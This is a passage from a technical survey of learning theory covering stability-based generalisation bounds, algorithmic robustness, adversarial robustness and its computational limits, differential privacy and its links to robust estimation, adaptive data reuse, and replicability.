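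Their proof treats the gap as an average of n terms, one for each example. Each term averages to zero over redraws of its own example, and the other examples affect it only slightly, so the fluctuations largely cancel. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the last factor of log n in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (August 2026).

Only the constants in the new bound can still be improved. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) showed that a gap of order β + 1/√n can occur with constant probability. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a learning algorithm whose gap matches the new bound for all but extremely small failure probabilities. The algorithm is artificial and uses exponentially many features, so ordinary algorithms may do better, but proving this requires more information about them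 than β.

### Models that memorise and still generalise

Uniform stability is not necessary for a small gap. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, changing a training example either leaves the loss on a given point the same or changes it by 1. A deterministic classifier with β below 1 would therefore have to ignore its training data. To apply the theory to classifiers, Bousquet and Elisseeff compute the loss from a real-valued score and threshold that score to get the label.

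An algorithm that fits every data set exactly cannot be uniformly stable. Reversing the label of one training example raises the loss at the original example from zero to its maximum. Many modern models reach zero training error and still perform well on new data, and uniform stability cannot explain why they perform well.

The exact formula for the expected gap shows how this is possible. The gap depends on how much training on an example improves the model's answer to that example. If the model would have labelled a photograph correctly without training on it, memorising the photograph adds nothing to the gap.

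The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, always has zero training error. Replacing one of the n training examples affects only new inputs that are closest to the old example or its replacement, on average about 2/n of them. Suppose 10% of all labels are randomly wrong, and neighbouring inputs otherwise have the same label. The rule then disagrees with 18% of new labels, because exactly one of the new input's label and its nearest neighbour's label is wrong with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9. The gap between training error and error on new inputs is therefore 0.18, even though replacing one example hardly affects the predictions for new inputs.

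This weaker, average form of stability still supports a different estimate of the error, the leave-one-out error, which comes from removing each example in turn, training on the rest and testing on the removed example. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that its expected value differs from the expected true error only by the average change in the loss at a new point when one example is removed. For the nearest-neighbour rule this change is at most about 1/n, so the leave-one-out error is also close to 18%. Bousquet and colleagues cite the rule as evidence that stability can give meaningful bounds for models that fit their training data exactly.

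### When learning requires stability

A problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest achievable loss as n grows, at a rate that holds for every data distribution. In ordinary classification and regression, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, and ERM then succeeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that in a broader setting, which includes clustering and general convex optimisation, a problem can be learnable even when ERM fails.

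In one example, the task is to find the centre of a distribution when each data point shows only a random half of its coordinates. The loss is the distance from the point, measured over the visible coordinates. Suppose every point is at 0 and there are 20 points in 2²⁰ dimensions, about a million. With probability 63%, some coordinate is hidden in all 20 points. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere has zero loss on the data, but its expected loss on a new point is ½. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) may return this vector, and a small change to the loss guarantees that it returns a similarly bad one. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² makes the algorithm stable and solves the problem in any number of dimensions.

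Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable if and only if some stable algorithm has a training loss that approaches the minimum. One direction follows from the swapping argument. For the other direction, if an algorithm's training loss and true loss approach the same value, the expected gap between them approaches zero. By the exact formula, training on an example then has little average effect on the loss at that example. Such algorithms must therefore be stable in this average sense, but they need not be uniformly stable.

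The theorem allows some successful algorithms to be unstable. For example, an algorithm could output an accurate classifier with its answers reversed at exactly the training inputs. If inputs never repeat, the classifier would remain accurate on new data, but its training error would be close to 100%. The algorithm would be unstable and would also fail the theorem's condition on training loss. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, add that learnability is a strong assumption. If the hypotheses include every measurable function, no algorithm can approach the best loss at the same rate for all distributions, so the theorem does not apply.

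### Stability and robustness to corruption

An algorithm can be stable without being robust to corruption. Suppose a million data points in 10,000 dimensions each have length at most 105. Replacing one point moves the mean by at most 0.00021, but an adversary who replaces 10% of them can move it by up to 21, because the small changes add up.

An estimator can also be robust without being stable, because a robustness guarantee limits only the distance from the estimate to the true value. Suppose we add 0.01 to the first coordinate of a robust mean estimate whenever an even number of data points have a positive first coordinate. The error increases by at most 0.01, so the estimator is still robust. But changing a single point can now move the estimate by about 0.01, however large the sample is.

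Iverson and colleagues therefore define a separate quantity, empirical sensitivity, as the greatest distance that strong contamination of a clean random sample can move the estimate. An estimator that is accurate on clean data and has low empirical sensitivity is also robust, because its error after corruption is at most its error on clean data plus the distance the estimate moved.

Robust estimation of a Gaussian mean has an unavoidable error of order η + √(d/n), and √(d/n) of this is present without corruption. One might therefore hope for an estimator that moves by only order η. In May 2026, Iverson and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. Any estimator whose error on clean Gaussian data is always of the optimal order √(d/n) must, for some true mean, have an empirical sensitivity of at least order

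η + √(ηd/n).

With d = 10,000, n = 1,000,000 and η = 1%, each term is 0.01, ignoring constants. The second term is larger whenever d/n exceeds η.

The η term arises because an accurate estimator must follow real changes in the mean. Shifting 1% of the points by one unit changes the average by 0.01. If the adversary chooses those points at random and η is small enough, the corrupted sample is hard to distinguish from a clean one whose true mean has moved by 0.01.

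The dimension affects stability through the estimator's variance. An estimator that hardly varied from sample to sample could not be accurate for every possible mean, so for some mean its variance, summed over all coordinates, must be of order d/n, which is 0.01 in the example. If the sample is divided into 100 blocks of 10,000 points, the Efron–Stein inequality bounds this variance by half the sum of the expected squared changes from redrawing each block. For at least one block, the expected squared change must therefore be at least 2 × 0.01/100 = 0.0002, which corresponds to a movement of about 0.014. This part of the sensitivity does not require false data, because the redrawn points come from the clean distribution.

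An exponential-time estimator matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The best known efficient estimator, from Chen, Ding and colleagues' work on private estimation, has sensitivity of order η + √(η√(d/n)), which is about 0.04 in the example instead of 0.02. Their low-degree lower bound applies only to estimators that must stay close to the sample mean, so it leaves open whether another efficient estimator could do better.

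### Can anyone test for stability?

Many algorithms are too complicated to prove stable, but one can test their stability by running them on pairs of data sets that differ in one example. A single large change between paired runs disproves uniform stability, though no finite number of runs can confirm it if there are infinitely many possible data sets.

A weaker property would often be enough, such as at most a 5% chance that replacing one example noticeably changes the prediction at a new point, but even this is hard to confirm. Suppose a test has N data points, the algorithm trains on n, and the test may wrongly certify an unstable algorithm at most 5% of the time.

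1. Take a perfectly stable algorithm and alter it so that it behaves erratically whenever its training set contains one of certain rare values.
2. Choose a data distribution in which slightly more than 5% of training sets contain such a value. The altered algorithm then lacks the required property.
3. With probability of about 0.95^(N/n), none of the N data points has a rare value, and the test cannot distinguish the altered algorithm from the original.
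4. If the original passes with probability p, the altered one therefore passes with probability at least about p × 0.95^(N/n). This may not exceed 5%, so p is at most about 0.05/0.95^(N/n).

When the available data is ten times the size of one training set, even a perfectly stable algorithm passes the test at most 8.4% of the time. This limit disappears only when the available data is about 59 times the size of a training set. The test may also run the algorithm on invented data, but if the data are real numbers, it has almost no chance of guessing the rare values. Kim and Barber established limits of this kind in *Black-Box Tests for Algorithmic Stability* (2021).

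If the data can take only finitely many values, a test could in principle try them all. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, show that when data are limited, this exhaustive search is essentially the only method that works for every algorithm. It is rarely practical, since even a questionnaire with 100 yes-or-no questions has about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. These limits apply only to tests that treat the algorithm as a black box. The stability proofs for ridge regression and stochastic gradient descent instead use the structure of the algorithm and need no data.

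## Robustness to nearby inputs

Algorithmic stability concerns changes to the training data. Xu and Mannor keep the training data fixed and call an algorithm robust if the model's loss at a training example is always close to its loss at similar new examples. This property, algorithmic robustness, does not involve corrupted data.

We divide the space of possible examples into K cells before seeing the data. An algorithm is (K, r)-robust if the trained model's loss at any training example is within r of its loss at every possible example in the same cell.

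An algorithm can be robust without being stable. For example, an algorithm might give every input in a region the majority label of the training examples there. If all examples in each cell come from the same region and have the same label, the loss is constant within the cell and r = 0. But in a region with 50 positive and 51 negative training examples, changing one negative label to positive reverses the prediction for the whole region, so the algorithm has the worst possible uniform stability. Conversely, an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same finely striped pattern of labels is perfectly stable, but r = 1 unless the cells are narrower than the stripes.

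### The bound and the cost of dimension

If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−δ the generalisation gap is at most

r + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof has three steps:

1. Compare each cell's share of the n training examples with its true probability. With probability at least 1−δ, the differences add up to at most the square-root term. K appears because chance could over-represent any of the 2^K possible groups of cells.
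2. The expected loss is an average over the cells, weighted by their probabilities. Using the training shares as weights instead changes it by at most the total from step 1.
3. Within a cell, the expected loss on a new example is within r of the loss at each training example. The reweighted average is therefore within r of the training loss.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with ten divisions per coordinate has 10^d cells in d dimensions, or 2 × 10^d if it also separates two labels. The table gives the square-root term for a million examples and δ = 1%.

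| Coordinates | Cells | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 2 million | 1.7 |
| 10 | 20 billion | 170 |

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information for six or more coordinates. Wider cells reduce K but increase r. If the loss changes at a bounded rate, the best cell width gives a bound of order n^(−1/(d+2)), and halving this bound in ten dimensions takes 4,096 times as much data.

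Neural networks can need very narrow cells. Xu and Mannor bound r by the cell width times a factor for each layer. Each factor depends on the size of the weights but not on the number of units. If each of ten layers can double a disturbance, keeping r below 0.1 takes about 10,000 divisions per coordinate.

### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor left open the problem of reducing the dependence on K. A 2017 paper claimed to have reduced it, but a 2020 paper refuted the claim and showed that the √K term is unavoidable for some distributions.

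Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, avoid this obstacle with a bound that depends on the data. They count only the T cells that contain at least one training example, and replace the square-root term with

(1 + √2)·√(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n.

There may be too many empty cells to bound the probability of each one separately. But their total probability is 1 minus that of the occupied cells, so it is enough to bound the probability of the occupied cells.

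The new term is far smaller than the old one when the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. If ten million examples with 100 coordinates occupy only 100 cells of the grid, the new term is 0.12, while the old one is more than 10⁴⁶.

The bound still depends on the dimension d through ln K, which is about 2.3d for this grid. MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. The cells have to separate the ten digits, so at least ten are occupied, and the new term is at least 1.9. Kawaguchi and colleagues report that T is far smaller than K on seven image data sets. But T cannot exceed n, so it must be far smaller than K when there are about 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, and this does not make the bound informative.

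The experiments also used coarser cells, based on three random weighted averages of an image's pixels. The images then occupied fewer than 30 of 100 cells. But for 60,000 images and T = 30, the new term is 0.18 and Xu and Mannor's is 0.05, because the new formula has larger constants and an extra logarithm. A more complicated version of the new bound can be smaller. Coarse cells also make r large. Averages over all the pixels mostly measure overall brightness, so each cell contains very different pictures, and a classifier is likely to be right on some and wrong on others. The experiments compare K with T and do not measure r.

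### Averages instead of worst cases

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a single occupied cell with both right and wrong answers makes r = 1. Than, Phan and Vu (2024) prove in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that when classes overlap, this happens even with the best possible classifier, however fine the cells. They replace r with an average over the cells, weighting each cell's largest difference in loss by its share of the training examples.

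For this loss, the average is the fraction of training examples that lie in mixed cells. Xu and Mannor's paper already contained an equivalent correction, called pseudo-robustness, which exempts some training examples from the condition and adds their fraction to the bound. The 2024 paper's larger change is to use the average loss within each cell instead of the worst case.

Than and colleagues used 10,000 cells to test these bounds on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. The table shows the least and most accurate networks.

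| | ResNet18 V1 | SwinTransformer B V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Bound from the worst difference in any cell | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| Bound from the worst difference in each cell | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Bound from the average difference in each cell | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Bound from the average loss in each cell | 0.63 | 0.44 |

The last two bounds are below 1 for all 20 networks. But nobody can compute the averages within cells exactly, so Than and colleagues estimated them from 50,000 held-out images. The error on that many held-out images bounds the second network's true error at about 0.17 with 99% confidence, without using cells. The new bounds therefore do little to explain, from the training data alone, why these networks generalise.

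### Is robustness necessary for generalisation?

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weak form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. They consider a growing training set and call an algorithm weakly robust if, for each n, there is a collection of possible data sets of size n with two properties:

- The probability that a fresh data set belongs to the collection tends to 1.
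- The largest amount by which the trained model's average loss on any data set in the collection exceeds its training loss is, in the limit, at most zero.

In their definition, an algorithm generalises if its expected loss is no greater than its training loss in the limit. Their theorem is that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust.

The two conditions are nearly the same. By the law of large numbers, a fixed model's average loss on a large fresh data set is almost always close to its expected loss. With 10,000 examples, these losses are within 0.02 of each other more than 99.9% of the time. Both conditions therefore compare the training loss with nearly the same number. Weak robustness does not involve cells or distances, so the theorem does not show that a model must treat similar inputs alike in order to generalise.

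An image classifier can be accurate on new images but not on slightly altered ones. In 2018, the best classifiers correctly labelled more than 95% of new images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Yet for most images, an adversary could make such a classifier give the wrong label with a change too small for people to notice. Even the best defence had an accuracy below 50% when an adversary could change each pixel by about 1% of its range.

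### Disturbed test inputs

A classifier's robust error is the probability that, for a random new input, it mislabels at least one point within an allowed distance. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers have a high robust error:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much data.
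3. Finding one takes too much computation.
4. Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

People recognise slightly altered photographs, which is evidence that robust classifiers exist. Bubeck and colleagues prove that learning one takes few examples in many cases. Suppose the task is one of N known possibilities, each with an accurate robust classifier. An algorithm can choose the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes on the training data, and the number of examples it needs is proportional to log N. For N = 2¹⁰⁰ and a robust error of 1%, that is about 7,000 examples, ignoring constants. But the algorithm may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers.

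To show that the third explanation is possible, they construct a task in which this search seems unavoidable. It extends the hidden-direction construction behind the SQ lower bounds for robust estimation. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Choose k secret perpendicular directions in d dimensions.
2. Along each secret direction, give points of the first class the values −1 and +1, and points of the second class the values 0, √3 and −√3, with the probabilities that match a Gaussian's low moments.
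3. In all other directions, draw both classes from a standard Gaussian.
4. Add one more coordinate, which is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second.

The added coordinate makes ordinary classification trivial, but an adversary who can move inputs by ρ can erase it. A robust classifier therefore has to use the secret directions. Anyone who knows them can classify reliably, because the two classes differ by at least 0.73 along each one, so with k = 100, points from different classes are at least 7.3 apart.

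The full construction uses more values, slightly blurred, so that both classes match many moments of a Gaussian. With unlimited computation, about d examples are then enough to find a robust classifier, but an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if each answer is exponentially precise.

Bubeck and colleagues believed that no efficient algorithm could solve the task, partly because the only problems of this kind known to have fast solutions involved linear equations over finite fields. Researchers have since found that lattice reduction can also quickly solve some problems of this kind when the hidden values are exact.

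### Cryptographic versions

Later in 2018, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues replaced the SQ bound with a cryptographic assumption in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. In their task, one class consists of random bit strings and the other of strings from a pseudorandom generator, which look random to anyone without a secret key. An extra coordinate again reveals the label. Once the adversary erases it, an efficient algorithm that did noticeably better than guessing would break the generator and so refute a standard assumption in number theory.

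A classifier with the key can recognise the generator's output, but Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that this is fast only if the adversary flips very few bits. The classifier has to try every set of bits that the adversary might have flipped. A string of 1,000 bits has about 170 million sets of three bits and about 10²³ sets of ten.

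Degwekar and colleagues solve this problem with error-correcting codes, which let a classifier with the key undo the flips. Their task has an efficient classifier that withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier that does better than guessing. Under a stronger assumption, about noisy linear equations, they construct another task in which an efficient algorithm can learn to generate new examples of both classes, but none can learn to classify them robustly.

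All these tasks are artificial. Each combines a hard classification problem with an obvious clue to the answer, and once the adversary removes the clue, the learner has to solve the hard problem. Ordinary photographs may not contain a comparable problem. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether this hardness also occurs for natural distributions.

Degwekar and colleagues prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but such a classifier is hard to learn, the task yields a one-way function, which is a basic cryptographic tool. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded cryptography, so they suggest that an efficient learning algorithm probably exists for natural tasks that have a robust classifier.

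This argument is weaker than it looks, because their theorem uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which a single efficient adversary must reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. A task on which fast algorithms reached 70% robust accuracy but no more would not meet this definition. Also, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time could still be too slow to use.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

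*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) strengthens the case that the amount of data is not the main obstacle to robust learning. For a class of VC dimension V, about V/α examples are enough to reach a robust error of α if some function in the class has zero robust error. Otherwise, about V/α² examples are enough to come within α of the lowest robust error in the class. These rates match those for ordinary learning up to constants, whereas earlier bounds could be exponential in V. They hold for any set of allowed disturbances that the algorithm knows.

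Their method keeps each training example with probability ½, finds the function in the class with the fewest robust mistakes on the examples kept, and takes a majority vote over all possible selections. The proof for the case without mistakes leaves out one example at a time:

1. Suppose that for q of the examples, the vote without that example mislabels some disturbed copy of it. At least half of the selections without the example must then give a function that is wrong at that copy. Every selection that includes the example gives a function that is right there.
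2. By counting, at least one selection in 16 gives a function that is wrong at q/5 or more of these q copies.
3. A class of VC dimension V can produce only about (eq/V)^V patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, where e is 2.718, so many selections must produce the same pattern.
4. A selection can produce that pattern only if it omits at least q/5 particular examples, which has probability at most 2^(−q/5). This is compatible with step 3 only if q is at most 60V.

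With n examples, the expected robust error is therefore at most about 60V/n. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions, where V = 101, about 600,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of about 1% or less. But the exact method trains 2ⁿ models, so the theorem shows how much data is enough, not whether a faster method exists.

These are worst-case rates, and robustness can still require more data for a particular distribution. Bubeck and colleagues cite a task with two well-separated Gaussians in which one example is enough for ordinary classification, but resisting small changes to every coordinate takes at least order √d examples.

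*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm for halfspaces that runs in d^Õ(1/α²) time when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution with thin tails and equal variance in every direction. Its ordinary error is within order α of the best halfspace's, and the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point the classifier labels differently is of order r + α. The exponent is about the same as for learning halfspaces under agnostic noise without a robustness requirement, so robustness adds little to the running time here. The algorithm fits a polynomial whose values are not too sensitive to noise, rounds it to a classifier that is robust at most inputs, and then corrects the remaining ones locally.

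*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026) considers the harder goal of competing with every classifier whose boundary lies close to few inputs, whatever the boundary's shape. It identifies an obstacle to extending the halfspace method to such broad classes. It also notes that, without assumptions about the inputs, learning the full class can require exponentially many examples. This is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, because the number of examples in their bound grows with the VC dimension, which can be very large for such a broad class.

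## Differential privacy, robustness and generalisation

Computer scientists devised differential privacy to protect the people whose records are in a data set. It is a strong form of algorithmic stability, so it also bounds the generalisation gap, and it gives some protection against corrupted data.

A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of data sets S and S′ that differ in one data point and every set O of outputs,

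P(A(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) is in O) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Privacy is called pure if δ = 0 and approximate otherwise, and δ is usually tiny.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its 10,000 patients who have a certain disease. One patient's record changes this share by at most 0.0001. The hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e for every 0.001 from the centre. Moving the centre by 0.0001 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^0.1, so ε = 0.1. Any published figure is therefore at most 10.5% more likely if a given patient is ill than if that patient is healthy. The noise is typically about 0.001, while the sampling error can be 0.005. For an average of n values between 0 and 1, the noise has scale 1/(εn).

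### Privacy as algorithmic stability

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, changing one training example changes an (ε, δ)-private algorithm's expected loss at any point by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The algorithm is therefore uniformly stable, and its expected generalisation gap has the same bound, which is 0.105 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) also proves a bound that holds with high probability. For example, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0 and about 7,200 examples, the gap exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 1%. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives a simpler proof with a better dependence on δ.

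The converse fails, since a stable algorithm need not be private. The exact average of the hospital's data is stable because one patient hardly moves it, but it is not private because changing one record can lower the probability of an output from 1 to 0.

Post-processing also preserves differential privacy, so anything computed from a private output without using the data again is at least as private. Uniform stability lacks this property. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier whose scores contain details of its training sample in their last digits. These digits hardly affect its loss, but someone could use them to build a second classifier that behaves very differently on the training sample and on new data.

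### Reusing the same data

Post-processing matters when analysts choose new questions after seeing earlier answers. Suppose 10,000 people each have a yes-or-no label and 10,000 yes-or-no features, all set by independent fair coin tosses. An analyst asks how often each feature agrees with the label, reverses the features that agree less than half the time, and predicts the label by a majority vote of the features. This classifier is right about 79% of the time on the same data but only 50% of the time on new people.

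If each answer included normal noise with standard deviation 0.05, the apparent accuracy would be only about 53%. The noise is ten times the sampling error, so it hides most of the chance agreement that the analyst exploited. Each answer would still usually be within 0.1 of the truth.

Privacy weakens gradually as answers accumulate. According to *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), k steps that are each private at level ε are together private at about ε√k, if δ may also grow. The number of adaptively chosen questions an efficient algorithm can answer grows roughly as n² if it adds noise in this way, but only in proportion to n if it gives exact averages. An exponential-time algorithm by Dwork and colleagues can answer exponentially many. They cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can go much beyond n², so adaptive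 data analysis also has an information–computation gap.

Machine-learning developers often reuse a holdout set, which they keep apart from the training data to check their models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose:

1. For each model, compare its average loss on the training set with its average loss on the holdout set.
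2. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, report only the training average.
3. Otherwise report the holdout average plus noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget B.
4. Stop when the budget runs out.

The developer learns little about the holdout set except when a model overfits, so the set's required size grows only logarithmically with the number of models and roughly as √B.

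### From privacy to robustness

Suppose a purely private algorithm gives an inaccurate answer with probability β on clean data. (This β is unrelated to the β of uniform stability.) An adversary now changes k of the n data points. If we make the changes one at a time, each multiplies the probability of an inaccurate answer by at most e^ε. After all k changes, the failure probability is therefore at most

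β·e^(εk).

When k is log(1/β)/(2ε), this equals √β. The algorithm thus tolerates a corruption rate η of about log(1/β)/(εn), up to a constant.

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, an adversary can change 69 points, or 0.69% of the data, and the failure probability rises only to 10⁻³. To tolerate 10% corruption in the same way, β would have to be about 10⁻⁸⁷. For a fixed ε, a constant corruption rate requires β to shrink exponentially with n. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) point out in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that running an algorithm many times, the usual way to reduce failures, does not help here because each run leaks more information. But the best private estimators often have very small failure probabilities anyway.

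The bound is nearly tight for the hospital's noisy share. The noise exceeds 0.01 with probability e^(−10). Changing 100 records could multiply this probability by e^10, bringing it to 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Changing 100 records can also move the true share by 0.01, so no stronger guarantee was possible.

Approximate differential privacy protects less against corruption, because each changed point can also add δ to the failure probability. With the usual choices of δ, the guarantee covers only about log(1/δ)/ε corrupted points.

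### From robustness to privacy

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently showed how to turn any robust estimator into a private one. Both use the inverse-sensitivity mechanism, which scores each possible answer by the number of data points that would have to change for the robust estimator to produce it. The mechanism then draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2).

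This is private because changing one data point changes every score by at most 1. Each answer's weight and the total weight therefore change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of each answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The lengths 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 metres have median 5.0. Suppose the mechanism can return any value from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The answer 5.0 has score 0, while 4.9 and 5.1 have score 1 because changing one measurement can make either of them the median. The answers 4.8 and 5.2 have score 2, and the other 96 have score 3. With ε = 1, the mechanism returns one of those 96 answers 88% of the time, which makes it useless for this sample. But with 1,000 measurements at each of the five lengths, moving the median to 5.1 takes about 500 changes, so the mechanism almost always returns 5.0, even with ε = 0.1.

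The same competition decides the accuracy in d dimensions. Suppose the robust estimator has error α at corruption rate η, and all answers lie within distance R of the origin. An answer with a score below ηn is one that the estimator could produce, to within α, from data with corruption rate η, so it must be accurate. Inaccurate answers have higher scores, but there may be very many of them, because the ball of radius R has about (R/α)^d times the volume of a ball of radius α. The penalty outweighs their number if

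η ≥ 2(d·log(R/α + 1) + log(1/β))/(εn).

Asi and colleagues prove that the private error is then at most 4α with probability at least 1−2β. With n = 100,000, ε = 1, R/α = 1,000 and β = 1%, the required η is 0.023% in one dimension and 1.4% in 100 dimensions.

The conversion from privacy to robustness has no such factor of d. In a fixed low dimension, the two conversions nearly match, and Asi and colleagues conclude that the best private error has the same order as the best robust error at a corruption rate of about log(n)/(εn). In high dimensions, the two conversions can differ by a factor of about d.

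Often the loss is smaller. For a Gaussian mean with identity covariance and an error of α, Hopkins and colleagues show that the mechanism needs on the order of

d/α² + d/(αε) + d·log(R)/ε

data points, which is optimal. For d = 10,000, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, ignoring constants, privacy raises the requirement from 1 million points to about 1.17 million. Pure privacy makes the dependence on R unavoidable. Approximate privacy can avoid it by first testing privately whether the data look well-behaved, then excluding all answers with high scores.

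The general analysis can overestimate the sample size needed when error is measured by the largest error in any single coordinate. It counts wrong answers anywhere in a cube of side 2η, but an adversary can't make all coordinates wrong by η at once, because the Euclidean error of a good estimator is only of order η. By counting only the answers that corruption can produce, Hopkins and colleagues reduce the middle term of the sample size from 100,000 to about 5,600 in the same example.

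### A faster mechanism

Even with a fast robust estimator, the mechanism is usually slow. Computing the score of one candidate answer means searching over all possible data sets for the nearest one that produces that answer. Sampling from the resulting distribution in d dimensions could also be hard, even if the scores were already known.

Sum-of-squares methods can solve both problems. Hopkins and colleagues treat the altered data set as unknown and use a semidefinite program to find plausible averages of its low-degree products. The new score of an answer is the smallest number of changes for which the program finds plausible averages whose mean is close to that answer. A low score still implies accuracy, because the proof of robustness is a sum-of-squares proof. The answers with scores below any given level also form a convex set, and fast methods exist for drawing random points from convex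 sets.

This gave the first polynomial-time estimator of a Gaussian mean with pure privacy and a nearly optimal sample size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about 2.7 million points in the example above with ε = 0.1, compared with about 10 million for earlier fast methods. The estimator also withstands corruption at a nearly optimal rate, but it requires the covariance to be the identity. Hopkins and colleagues note that matching this sample size when the covariance is only bounded would also improve on the best fast robust estimators, which researchers have been unable to do for years.

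### Hardness carries over

A fast private algorithm with a small enough failure probability is also robust. Evidence that no fast robust algorithm exists for a problem is therefore also evidence that no fast private algorithm can solve it with such a small failure probability.

Georgiev and Hopkins apply this to a Gaussian mean with only k non-zero coordinates, using Brennan and Bresler's assumption about planted cliques. If the error and ε are constants and β = e^(−k), an efficient private algorithm needs at least about k^(4/3) data points, while an exponential-time one needs about k, ignoring logarithms. For k = 1,000, that means about 10,000 and 1,000 data points. Georgiev and Hopkins conjecture that the efficient algorithm needs k², or a million.

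Another example is learning parities. A parity is the product of an unknown subset of d coordinates, each +1 or −1. For an error of α, a known efficient private algorithm needs about d·log(1/β)/(εα) examples, while (d + log(1/β))/(εα) are enough with unlimited computation. An efficient private algorithm that closed this gap completely would tolerate a constant fraction of false labels, and could therefore solve noisy linear equations modulo 2. That problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no such algorithm exists unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

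In practice, nobody needs a failure probability as small as e^(−1,000). At an ordinary failure probability, such as β = 1%, the argument implies robustness to only a few changed points, so it gives almost no evidence against the existence of fast private algorithms at that level.

Chen and colleagues used both conversions in their March 2026 work on Bayesian estimation. They assume the unknown mean was drawn from a known Gaussian distribution, the prior. Without privacy, the best estimate is the posterior mean, which shrinks the sample mean towards the centre of the prior. The posterior mean is half the sample mean for 10,000 data points of variance 1 and a prior centred at zero with standard deviation 0.01. A private algorithm must therefore estimate the sample mean of the clean data, which corruption can easily disturb.

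Their efficient robust estimator does this with an error of about η + √(η√(d/n)), ignoring logarithms. The robustness-to-privacy conversion replaces η with about d/(εn), so the extra error due to privacy becomes

d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)·n^(3/4)) + d/(εn).

With unlimited computation, only the second term remains. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, the first term is about three times the second at ε = 1, but both are 0.1 at ε = 0.1. The gap therefore disappears when privacy is strict enough.

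Their evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid the first term comes from applying Georgiev and Hopkins's conversion to a low-degree bound for the robust problem, with β at about e^(−d). Then log(1/β) is about d, so both conversions relate privacy to the same corruption rate, d/(εn), without losing a factor of d. The lower bound does not apply for larger β. For linear regression, Chen and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm with the same rate and similar evidence of a gap.

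### Replicability

A scientific result should hold when another team repeats the study on new data. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs that use the same random choices on independent samples from the same distribution give exactly the same output with probability at least 1−ρ. The first team can publish a random seed so that others can make the same random choices.

To make the hospital's estimate replicable, two teams could each sample 10,000 patients and round the share to a grid with spacing 0.1. On a fixed grid, they would disagree half the time if the true share lay halfway between two grid points. If they instead use the seed to shift the grid by the same random amount, their estimates round differently at most about 6% of the time, whatever the true share. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.05.

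Bun and colleagues prove that replicability and privacy are closely related, although replicability looks much stricter. One can make a replicable algorithm private by running it on about log(1/δ)/ε separate samples with the same random seed. Most runs give the same output, and a standard method can select it privately because one person's data can affect only one run.

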